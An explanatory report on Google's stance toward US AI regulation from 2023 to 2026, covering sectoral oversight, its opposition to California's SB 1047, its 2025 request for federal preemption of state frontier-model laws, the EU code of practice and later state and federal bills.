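# Google's position on comprehensive AI regulation and federal preemption in the United States

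## Google's first proposals, 2023 to 2024: existing regulators instead of one AI law

Google, the developer of the Gemini AI models, has argued since 2023 that the United States should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through the agencies and laws it already has. The company opposes a single broad AI law like the one the European Union adopted in 2024. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and its parent company Alphabet, has been the main public advocate for this position. Google has since expanded it. In March 2025 the company asked the White House to support overriding state AI laws, as Axios reported in *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), and in June 2026 it proposed a federally supervised body to set standards for the most capable models. Google first set out its position in a handful of papers, regulatory comments and blog posts from 2023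 and 2024.

### Two ways to regulate AI

Horizontal regulation means one law that covers AI across all industries. Sectoral regulation leaves AI to the agency that already regulates each field, so the Food and Drug Administration handles AI in medical devices and banking supervisors handle AI in lending. Supporters of both approaches call them "risk-based", meaning that duties grow with the harm a use could cause. European legislators sorted uses by risk in the statute itself, while Google would leave much more of that sorting to the agencies.

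The EU AI Act is the main example of the horizontal design. The research institute LawAI describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework made specifically for AI, unlike product liability or data protection law, which applied to AI only incidentally. The Act has four tiers. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. Lighter transparency duties cover systems such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. Most other software falls in the bottom tier, with hardly any new duties.

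Alongside the tiers, the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as Gemini, which can serve many uses. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the largest models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply before anyone has decided what to use a model for, and a purely sectoral system has no obvious equivalent. The duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, start later. The Act as passed set August 2026 for these, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving that to December 2027 at the latest.

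In the United States, states also make law. Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law that conflicts with it, an effect called federal preemption. Congress can write preemption into a statute, and courts can infer it where federal rules fill a whole field or where a state rule obstructs a federal one. A federal statute may set a floor that states can build on or a ceiling they cannot exceed. Preemption is separate from the choice between horizontal and sectoral rules, because Congress could leave AI to existing agencies and still let California pass its own AI law.

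### A hiring tool under both designs

For example, a vendor might sell software that ranks job applicants, and an employer might interview only the top twenty.

The EU Act's high-risk duties require most of the work before the sale. The vendor must run a risk-management process, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and test the tool's accuracy. It must then assess its own compliance and register the tool in an EU database. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep the logs and tell applicants about its use. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. National authorities can fine a company that breaches these duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm. They don't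 have to show that the tool harmed anybody.

The main federal employment statutes in the United States apply to software that ranks job applicants, though they make no special provision for it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and other statutes cover age and disability. If the software rejects women at a much higher rate than men, an applicant can file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates and may sue. The applicant may sue as well. As with a paper test, the employer then has to show that the ranking is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if it shows this, it can lose if it refused a less discriminatory alternative.

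This system acts mostly against employers and mostly after the harm is done. It is less clear whether vendors are also liable, although in 2024 a federal court in California let a case proceed against the software company Workday on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Applicants may never learn that software ranked them, which makes it hard to complain. Enforcement also depends partly on politics. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects without proof of intent, the kind of case that biased software tends to produce.

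Title VII sets minimum protections that states and cities can add to. New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. A federal law that displaced local AI rules could end that audit requirement while leaving Title VII in place. Drafters of such laws often want to exempt "generally applicable" state laws, such as ordinary discrimination statutes. But LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* predicts long litigation over what that phrase covers, with different courts reaching different answers.

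### The May 2023 white paper

Google first outlined its approach in a spring 2023 post, *A shared agenda for responsible AI progress*. Google argued that policymakers should build on existing regulation, aim new rules at applications of AI, and hold AI to the same standard as the processes it replaces, since "even imperfect AI systems can improve on existing processes".

Google published the white paper *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence* on 19 May 2023, two months after an open letter had called for a pause in training the most powerful models. In *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, the post that introduced the paper, Walker (2023) dismissed such a pause as unlikely to work. Much of the paper deals with research funding, workforce training and trade. Its first regulatory proposal is that governments require agencies to publish detailed guidance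 on how their existing powers, such as those over discrimination or safety, apply to AI, and on how companies can demonstrate compliance using international standards. The paper also recommends that agencies report regularly on gaps in capacity that make it harder for companies to comply or for regulators to supervise them.

Google then recommended binding requirements for high-risk systems:

- documentation of the intended uses, the known inappropriate uses and the known risks, with advice for the organisations that deploy the system;
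- a risk assessment by "independent internal or external experts";
- disclosure of the results, with protection for trade secrets;
- practices in line with technical standards as those develop;
- proportionate penalties for breaches, with "reasonable opportunities to cure issues" because the technology is new.

These duties would apply in every sector, which puts the white paper closer to the EU Act than Google's reputation for opposing cross-sector rules would suggest. The paper is much softer than the Act, though, because the assessor could be a company employee and a company in breach would get a chance to fix the problem. Google also left open who would enforce the duties, and whether one statute should impose them or each agency should write its own.

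The definition of high risk matters as much as the duties. Google would cover applications that pose "a material risk of significantly harming people or property" or that endanger access to essential services. The hiring tool might not qualify. A vendor could argue that a job is not an essential service and that a low ranking is not a significant harm, while a regulator could argue the opposite. The EU Act leaves much less room for dispute because it lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

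The white paper also recommended that governments clarify the liability of researchers, creators, implementers and end users for the misuse of AI. Uncertainty of this kind was at issue in the Workday case. Google was concerned about fragmented rules between countries, and wanted trade agreements to keep them from treating the same application differently. The paper did not recommend preempting American state law.

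### A hub and spokes instead of a "Department of AI"

A month later, in June 2023, Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke approach" to federal AI regulation in a filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce. The NTIA had asked how to hold AI developers and users accountable, and it received more than 1,400 comments. Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI’s calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) quotes Google's filing at length. The hub would be a central technical agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and standards and had already published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The spokes would be the sector regulators. For the hiring tool, NIST might work out how to measure bias in a ranking, and the EEOC would decide whether a given ranking broke the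 law.

Google contrasted this approach with a "Department of AI". It argued that banking and health care raise different problems, and that regulators with experience in those fields would handle them better than a new agency writing "upstream rules that are not adaptable to the diverse contexts" of use. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted the new agency. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Congress in May that such an agency should license the developers of advanced AI. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*, Microsoft's comment to NTIA proposed licensing for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on.

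Walker's position was more flexible than the one in the filing. According to Newsio, he told The Washington Post that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator that would license large language models, but that government should look at the technology "more holistically" and that NIST was well placed to lead. At the time, the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* raised a practical problem with having NIST lead: it has no power to enforce rules, and only Congress could give it any. Under Google's plan, the hub could only advise, and every binding decision would depend on a sector regulator having the authority and the will to act.

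### From duties to opportunities

Google's tone changed when it published its *AI Opportunity Agenda* on 14 November 2023, two weeks after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In *An opportunity agenda for AI*, Walker (2023) urged governments to look beyond "harms to avoid and risks to mitigate" and toward "opportunities to seize". The recommendations covered computing infrastructure, workforce training and wider adoption of AI. One related to the hub and called for a central pool of experts who could advise agencies across government. The *AI Opportunity Agenda* built on the May white paper and did not withdraw it, but Walker's summary does not mention documentation, risk assessments or penalties.

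Google was also fairly relaxed about Europe's AI rules in this period. In The Hill's *Google global affairs chief says global alignment on AI ‘going surprisingly well’*, Walker saw "a lot of positive alignment" between the European rules, the White House order and NIST's framework. He did tell a business audience in Europe to aim for "the best AI rules, not the first AI rules", as Digital Watch reported in *Google’s chief legal officer calls for pro-innovation EU AI rules*.

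By June 2024 state legislators had become the more pressing concern. Walker (2024), in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, opened by citing bills "from Connecticut to California" and counted more than 600 in the states. Three of the seven principles restate the case for sectoral regulation. Lawmakers should fill gaps in existing law without duplicating it, because "if something is illegal without AI, then it's illegal with AI". They should also adopt the hub-and-spoke model and make "every agency an AI agency", which Walker supported by noting that the country has no Department of Engines and no single law for all uses of electricity. The other four principles are to support innovation, focus on what AI systems produce rather than the science behind them, strike a copyright balance that keeps public data available for training, and seek alignment between jurisdictions.

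In that last principle, Walker wrote that regulation should reflect "truly national approaches", the phrase that matters most for what came later. He did not ask Congress to override state law, but the worry about fragmentation had shifted from foreign countries to American states. The list left out the white paper's general duties for high-risk systems. Google endorsed five federal bills, and PYMNTS's *AI Regulation* names two of them: the Future of AI Innovation Act, which concerned standards and research, and the AI Grand Challenges Act, which would fund prize competitions. Neither would have imposed similar duties on developers.

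### California's SB 1047

Walker presumably had in mind SB 1047, the California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Unlike both designs described so far, it targeted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and their developers, regardless of how the models were used. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes safeguards against "critical harms", duties for the companies that supply the computing power, and a new state entity to oversee the developers. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the harms it addressed included mass casualties and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage.

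Google wrote to lawmakers opposing California's SB 1047. In the letter, quoted in Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), Google said the bill would make "California one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". This argument about where companies would choose to work would apply to nearly any strict state law. Industry associations made the argument about state versus federal jurisdiction. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, joined other groups in a letter that argued Washington was already addressing the subject and the bill would add confusion to an increasingly fragmented set of rules. Congress had passed no law regulating frontier models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opens with a statement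 by current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of risks as serious as the loss of control of autonomous systems.

The bill passed the state Senate 32 to 1 in May. In August Wiener dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury in response to industry advice, and both chambers approved the amended text, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He partly shared Google's reasoning, objecting that the bill singled out models by size and cost regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. But he also wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act, which is hard to reconcile with Google's call for "truly national approaches". In October Terra Terwilliger, a director at Google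 DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, asked for clarity and consistency in AI rules, as Brice reported in *Google DeepMind director calls for clarity and consistency in AI regulations* (2024).

### The case for sector regulators, and the gap in it

The best argument for Google's view is that the same software can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. A language model might rank job applicants in one product and write video game dialogue in another. Bias matters far more in hiring than in the game, where a rule strict enough for hiring would waste money. Tech Policy Press' *The US must prioritize use case AI regulation* applies this argument to recommendation algorithms, with the Securities and Exchange Commission as the natural supervisor when an investment firm uses one, and the Federal Trade Commission as the agency that knows more about discrimination and privacy on social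 media. Agencies like these already have investigators, case law and a working knowledge of the harms in their field, all of which a new department would have to acquire.

This view had support outside the industry. Newsio quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a frequent critic of AI companies, as also objecting to regulating AI separately from everything else. But Bender wanted a much stricter sectoral system than Google did, with certification suited to each system's purpose before deployment and existing agencies that assert their jurisdiction.

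The International Center for Law & Economics argues that rules written for a technology whose uses are still unknown tend to forbid some good uses and fail to catch some bad ones. *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'*, from the free-market R Street Institute, objects to certification schemes that treat new tools as "guilty until proven innocent". A separate AI regulator would also add costs, since a company that had to satisfy both it and a medical regulator would pay twice for some of the same work. Neither the white paper nor Walker's principles give a figure for those costs.

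The main objection is that general-purpose models are not confined to one sector. If a model helps someone design a pathogen or break into computer networks, it may have had that capability before any bank, hospital or employer deployed it. A hospital regulator has little reason to inspect the model's developer and may lack the power to do so. In its March 2024 report, written after reading the comments, NTIA agreed that accountability often needs sector knowledge and cited Google's hub-and-spoke proposal. But it also found that foundation models carry risks across sectors, that not every sector regulator has enough expertise, and that agencies would probably need more capacity and possibly new legal powers. It also cited a comment from The Future Society, a policy organisation, which feared a "regulatory vacuum" in which developers of general-purpose systems race to the bottom.

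Garcia (2023), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, a filing by a consumer advocacy group, proposed that sector regulators handle immediate harms while a central AI regulator monitors the whole field and builds expertise. This structure resembles Google's, but its central body would have regulatory power, whereas Google's hub, NIST, would advise.

Google did accept some new AI rules at the time, but in little detail. In *A shared agenda for responsible AI progress* it accepted them for "truly novel challenges", and in his 2024 principles Walker accepted new law where existing law falls short. Neither document specifies who decides that a gap exists or who has to fill it. Google went slightly further in the security section of the white paper, where it advised governments to consider thresholds of size or capability above which AI systems might need additional oversight, but it suggested no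 threshold and named no overseer. Google opposed SB 1047, which set a threshold and, until the August amendments, included a dedicated state division to oversee developers above it.

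## The March 2025 submission: override state laws and resist foreign rules

On 13 March 2025, Google asked the White House to support a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models, less than six months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It made the request in a 12-page filing to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president and was gathering ideas for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The office received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget.

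Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) devotes one paragraph to preemption. Most of the filing concerns other subjects, such as electricity for data centres, export controls, access to training data and government purchasing. Its tone is closer to that of the November 2023 *AI Opportunity Agenda* than to that of the May 2023 white paper. Google complained that "AI policymaking has paid disproportionate attention to the risks" and had often ignored the harm misguided regulation does.

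### Which state laws Google wanted to override

Google described the state laws in three slightly different ways. In its summary, it referred to "a chaotic patchwork of state laws on frontier AI development". In a later heading, it called more broadly for federal legislation against "a patchwork of laws at the state level, especially for frontier AI development". The word "especially" implies that other state AI laws might be preempted too. Under that heading, Google asked for preemption of "state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". Its blog post about the filing used the narrow version, which covers laws on frontier AI development.

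The choice of words could matter a great deal in a statute. All three versions cover a bill like SB 1047. A state version of New York City's bias audits for hiring tools is a harder case. It doesn't regulate frontier development, but a vendor that built its ranking tool on Gemini could argue that the audit rule "affects" a frontier model.

Google probably meant the narrow version, since the reasons it gave hardly apply to hiring audits. But it did not define a frontier model or exempt ordinary state laws on discrimination, fraud or product safety. It also did not say whether states could add to the federal rules, although the phrase "unified national framework" suggests they could not. In the same paragraph, it asked for a national approach to privacy, again blaming differences between states for slowing innovation.

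Google's main reason was that regulating frontier models is "properly a federal prerogative", because the rules should focus on national security. This argument has some merit, since a developer trains a model once and offers it in every state, so a California rule about training would in practice affect what people in Ohio can use. Federal agencies also hold the classified knowledge about weapons that a serious test of a model may require. However, states often regulate products sold nationwide, and California's chemical warning labels appear on goods across the country. A state law requiring developers to publish their safety plans also seems unlikely to harm national security.

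The White House could not have granted the request alone because, as OpenAI (2025) noted in its own filing the same day, overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

### Rules for uses, and few for developers

For AI applications, Google repeated its case for sectoral regulation. It said autocorrect and an emergency-room medical tool carry very different risks, and it wanted governments to build on existing sector rules and intervene directly "only where demonstrably necessary". This was a retreat from the white paper, which had recommended binding documentation and risk assessments for high-risk systems. In 2025 Google discussed such duties only as ones a government might impose, and advised on how to divide them.

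Google also argued that technical standards may often work better than terms or thresholds written into law, because standards keep pace with the technology. A legal threshold based on the cost of a single training run could miss the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost its developer only about $6 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discusses this case and warns that small, efficient models may escape fixed limits.

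But to preempt state laws on frontier models, Congress would also have to define which models those are. It could leave the definition to a standards body, which would then decide how far federal preemption extends. Google did not address this.

Google proposed that whoever has the most control over a step should be liable for it. With the hiring tool, the employer would be liable for how it used the rankings, the vendor for how its software produced them, and the developer of the underlying model for giving the vendor adequate documentation. This seems sensible, since the developer may never learn that anyone is using its model to rank job applicants.

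Google then added that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", which is harder to reconcile with basing responsibility on control. Suppose someone persuades a model to help them break into a hospital's computer network. The user is plainly to blame, but only the developer could have trained the model to refuse and tested whether it did so reliably. If responsibility depended on control, the developer would share the blame, but under Google's rule on misuse it would bear none. In 2023 Google had only asked governments to clarify who is liable for misuse.

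Google took a similar position on disclosure. It supported model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities and limits, and called them an industry norm. It opposed mandatory disclosures that would expose trade secrets, help competitors copy a product or show attackers how to get around safeguards. These risks are real, but a disclosure law can account for them. According to CSIS, the state frontier laws and bills let developers publish redacted or summarised safety plans.

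### One government test for every market

Google wanted the federal government to be able to evaluate frontier models in fields where the government has special expertise, such as cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Under its proposal, NIST and the rest of the Commerce Department would create voluntary evaluations, write security guidance, do research on safety benchmarks and help a private testing industry develop.

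Other countries would then accept the results. Google called this "home government" testing and summed it up as "test once, run everywhere". For example, the Commerce Department might test whether a new version of Gemini gives meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. A European regulator would accept the result and let Google sell the model without another government test.

Replacing foreign tests with American ones would save developers money and keep sensitive details about weapons in fewer hands. Google had "aligned countries" in mind, so the United States would presumably not have to accept China's assessment of a Chinese model. But countries that accepted the American tests would have to trust a government with an interest in its own companies' exports. They would also be relying on tests that American developers could decline, since Google wanted the evaluations to be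 voluntary. Google also wanted federal rules to replace state ones, so the US government would be the main overseer of its models both at home and abroad.

### Objecting to Europe's rules and signing the code

Google named the EU only once in the filing, as an example of a jurisdiction considering overly broad disclosure requirements. It named no government in its sharpest passage on foreign law. There it argued that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models", complained that some governments were burdening AI in ways that would mainly affect American companies, and asked federal agencies to push back through commercial diplomacy.

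The EU AI Act is an obvious candidate for the "checkpoint", because its duties for general-purpose models apply before anyone has chosen a use for them. The word describes those duties only loosely, though, since developers do not need an EU licence to train or release a model.

On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that spells out what the Act requires of general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. On 30 July Walker announced that Google would sign (Kroet, 2025). In Google's announcement, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, he acknowledged that the final code was better for Europe's economy than the early version. He still worried that the Act and the code would slow AI in Europe, and he objected to departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements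 that expose trade secrets. He did not identify the provisions he meant.

Google conceded little legally by signing the code, so it could sign for practical reasons and keep opposing the law. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August whether or not a developer had signed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the code as one way to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign must explain its own measures to the Commission's AI Office and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the code, and they can withdraw at any time.

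Still, the commitments are more specific than anything Google had offered in Washington. CSIS reports that the code requires outside evaluation of the most advanced models, unless a model resembles one already considered safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Developers must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

Google could also have avoided the copyright chapter. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and must show by other means that it meets the remaining duties. Meta refused to sign. Google accepted the whole code, as MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) confirmed.

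Walker continued to criticise European regulation in a Brussels speech, which Varona (2025) covered on 1 October in *Alphabet CLO Urges Europe To Clear Hurdles For AI*. Walker urged policymakers to "oversee outputs, not inputs", fill gaps in existing law and avoid "sweeping rules". He cited a Danish government study that put the cost of new regulations at an additional €124 billion a year for European businesses and public administration. He presented that figure as the cost of new regulations generally, so it doesn't show what the AI Act costs.

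The AI Act is a single law for 27 countries, so uniform rules are evidently not enough for Google, which also wants them to be light. That preference is relevant to its argument against a patchwork of state laws in the United States.

### How big was the patchwork?

Supporters of preemption often start with the number of state AI bills. In its March filing, OpenAI counted 781 so far in 2025. By the end of the year there were 1,208, of which 144 became law, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* from the legislative tracker MultiState. In 2024 there were 634 bills, and 99 became law.

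Few of those laws put much of a burden on a company like Google. MultiState found that 67 of the 144 dealt with deepfakes, 27 imposed no requirements, and 22 applied only to government. The other 28 placed specific duties on private developers or deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. These included safety laws for frontier developers in California and New York, but both passed after Google's filing, so the "chaotic patchwork" of frontier safety rules in March 2025 consisted of proposals.

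Other counts had similar results. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them, in 12 states, regulated developers or deployers specifically. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the claim that states had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. In *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*, he concluded that about 40% were not really about AI, and that perhaps 40 bills a year mattered for frontier development. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited a tracker limited to general rules for private companies, which listed 56 bills in July 2025, six of which had passed.

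States have kept passing AI laws since then. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by 1 July 2026, slightly fewer than at the same point in 2025. Engine, a group that represents startups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that inconsistency is the main problem, because a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations.

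These counts weaken the rhetoric more than the underlying argument, since one strict California law could change how Google trains every model, while a hundred deepfake laws might barely affect it. The argument depends on how much the differences between state laws cost, and there is little evidence on that.

### What differing rules cost

The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up about 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. Even if that figure is right, it is the cost of being regulated at all, whereas the patchwork argument depends on the extra cost of complying with several different laws. A single federal law with strict duties could be just as expensive.

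Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, relies on a projection that Colorado's 2024 AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in economic output. That law dealt broadly with discrimination by AI systems and did not focus on frontier models, and Colorado's legislators have since scaled it back. A representative of the App Association, an industry group, warned of heavy costs for small businesses but conceded to S&P Global that the full economic impact "remains uncertain". *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls empirical grounding for estimates of regulatory cost "much-needed".

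The cost argument is most persuasive when it concerns small companies. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), a commentary, argues that large technology companies have the legal teams to absorb the cost of differing state laws, while startups don't. That may well be true of rules on hiring or insurance. But it gives much weaker support to Google's request about frontier models, because the main duties in California's and New York's frontier laws fall on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups could still be affected if those developers raised their prices or withheld a model, but nobody in this debate seems to have measured that.

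### Are the state laws converging?

Critics of preemption can also point out that the main frontier laws are becoming more alike. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment observed that three state bills on frontier models shared a core of transparency rules and had dropped some of the most disputed parts of SB 1047. CSIS later compared six state bills and laws with the EU code and two sets of voluntary commitments, covering developments through June 2026. In all of them, developers must write and publish a safety framework, assess their models for severe risks, and take steps to reduce those risks.

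The three states' laws still differ. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days, and only Illinois requires outside audits. But a developer can satisfy all three states by meeting the shortest deadline and hiring an auditor. None of these duties forces a company to break one state's law to obey another's, so complying with all three should cost close to what the strictest law costs alone, and well below the sum of all three. Google had also accepted many similar duties in Europe by signing the code.

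Google could fairly reply that if everyone follows the strictest law, one state's legislature in effect sets the rules for the whole country, and the next legislature can always add something, as Illinois did with its audits. Some state bills also define "artificial intelligence" differently, a more basic difficulty raised in a case for preemption published by Lawfare. And in March 2025 Google could not have known that the states would settle on fairly moderate laws. They did so partly under pressure from the industry, which had opposed mandatory outside evaluation in both California and New York.

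Convergence among state laws therefore weakens the case for urgent preemption but supports a federal law that copies their common provisions. CSIS recommends roughly this approach, using the states as test beds for a national standard. Such a law would impose duties on developers, and Google's filing omits those duties.

### What would replace the state laws

Preemption removes a state's rules whether or not Congress replaces them. Google asked for a "unified national framework" but described no binding duty it would impose on frontier developers. It offered voluntary evaluations, technical standards, model cards and closer cooperation with government on security threats. Sector regulators would still police particular uses, but that would not cover the cross-sector risks NTIA had raised in 2024. Google also wanted to protect developers from liability for misuse, which would weaken lawsuits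 that might otherwise fill part of the gap.

Voluntary measures have had some success. CSIS reports that by June 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had agreed with Google DeepMind and four other developers to evaluate models before release. But companies can choose not to participate, so even if Google tests its models thoroughly, its competitors don't have to. CSIS also cites a 2025 safety index in which only three of seven leading developers reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological terrorism.

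Congress could override state laws without leaving this gap. Hayden, who accepts that a well-drafted federal law might be useful, notes that lawmakers can draw preemption narrowly and let states adopt stronger protections for children and consumers. Congress could also specify that a state rule is preempted only once an equivalent federal rule is in force, a condition Google's filing did not include.

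OpenAI asked for much the same thing as Google but framed it as an explicit trade, in which companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government would get relief from state rules on frontier model security. Anthropic (2025), which filed a week earlier, focused on building the government's capacity to test models and did not make preemption one of its main requests. It also supported stronger duties for developers than Google did, arguing that developers should have to test their systems for critical national security risks if evidence of such risks emerges.

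## State laws and federal bills, 2025 to 2026: what Google backed and opposed

By December 2026, Congress had not passed the override of state law that Google asked for in March 2025. Several federal attempts had failed or stalled, while states had passed laws about frontier models and chatbots. Google's role is easier to trace in the states than in Washington because its representatives testified on particular state bills.

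### The federal attempts

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban covered laws on everything from frontier models to hiring software, except those that treat AI like any other technology. The bill included no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

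The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to approve the ban. The ban went well beyond what Google had requested in its March filing, where it focused on frontier models and asked for a national framework to replace the state laws.

After an attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The order did little to discourage state legislators. Six months later, Fortune (2026) reported that Congress had stalled and states were increasingly regulating AI.

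The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. It recommended that states not regulate AI development or penalise developers when others use their models to break the law. It also recommended relying on existing sector regulators instead of creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI. All of this is close to what Google had requested a year earlier. However, Google does not appear to have published a position on either the order or the framework, and its June 2026 policy paper mentions neither.

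On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but they could still regulate its use and deployment. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework explaining how they judge whether a model could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. Breaches could cost developers up to $1 million a day.

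The draft therefore included the binding duties that Google's 2025 filing had left out. Safety groups still opposed it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its focus on catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Google's June paper does not mention the draft, although both came out that month and call for published safety frameworks.

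### Three state laws under three proposals

These proposals would have quite different effects on existing state laws. Three laws make useful test cases:

- California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
- Colorado's law on high-risk AI, in its scaled-back form, deals with automated tools that influence important decisions such as hiring and lending.
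- Hawaii's Act 248, signed in July 2026, regulates chatbots that act as companions.

| State law | Google's wording, March 2025 | White House framework, March 2026 | House draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Overrides it | Overrides it | Moves its main duties into federal law |
| Colorado's high-risk law | Overrides it only on the broadest reading | Probably overrides at least part of it | Leaves most or all of it in force |
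| Hawaii Act 248 | Overrides it only on the broadest reading | Spares protections for children; the rest is uncertain | Probably leaves it in force |

SB 53 is the easiest law to classify because it regulates only frontier development. The House draft would still treat it more gently than the other two proposals would. According to a document from Trahan's office, reported by Roll Call, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. The bill itself does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. The draft would simply displace another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

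Colorado's law raises the same difficulty as New York City's hiring audits. Under Google's broadest wording, a vendor whose hiring software runs on Gemini could claim an exemption, while a competitor using an older and simpler model could not, even though job applicants face the same risk from both. The White House was more openly hostile to the Colorado law. Trump's December order had criticised it by name, and the White House framework would also limit state rules on the use of AI.

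The Hawaii law is harder to classify. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the Trump administration asked Congress not to preempt state rules protecting children from harmful chatbots. But some of the Hawaii law's requirements, including a protocol for users who mention suicide, also protect adults. The House draft would probably spare the whole law because it governs a product offered to the public. A developer might object that stopping a chatbot from producing certain outputs often means training the model differently, which is development. The word "specifically" in the draft weakens that argument, but a court would have to settle it.

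### Did Google support the frontier safety laws?

Google wrote in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) that it had supported state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. But the company opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and complained of a "chaotic patchwork" in 2025.

Google did not name the laws, say when it had supported them or list the changes it had wanted. The obvious candidates are SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, though the claim could also refer to other bills. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump's order. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, after Google published its paper.

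Endorsing a bill while it might still fail is a bigger commitment than accepting it after it passes. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the California legislature's final vote. Google does not appear to have made a comparable public endorsement of SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. It may have backed one of them privately with legislators, or dropped its opposition after winning amendments, and it could reasonably describe either as support.

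Google's claim is at least compatible with its wish for federal control, since a company can accept state frontier laws for now and still want Congress to replace them. In the same paper, Google repeated its 2025 argument that the federal government should lead on matters of national security. Unlike in 2025, it also presented the state laws' main requirements as a suitable basis for national rules.

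### Google's testimony on a chatbot bill

Chatbots became a priority for state legislators after several families alleged that AI companions had contributed to teenagers' suicides. Oregon passed a chatbot law in March 2026. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* identified similar bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska, and reported that Google had voiced support for those in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska.

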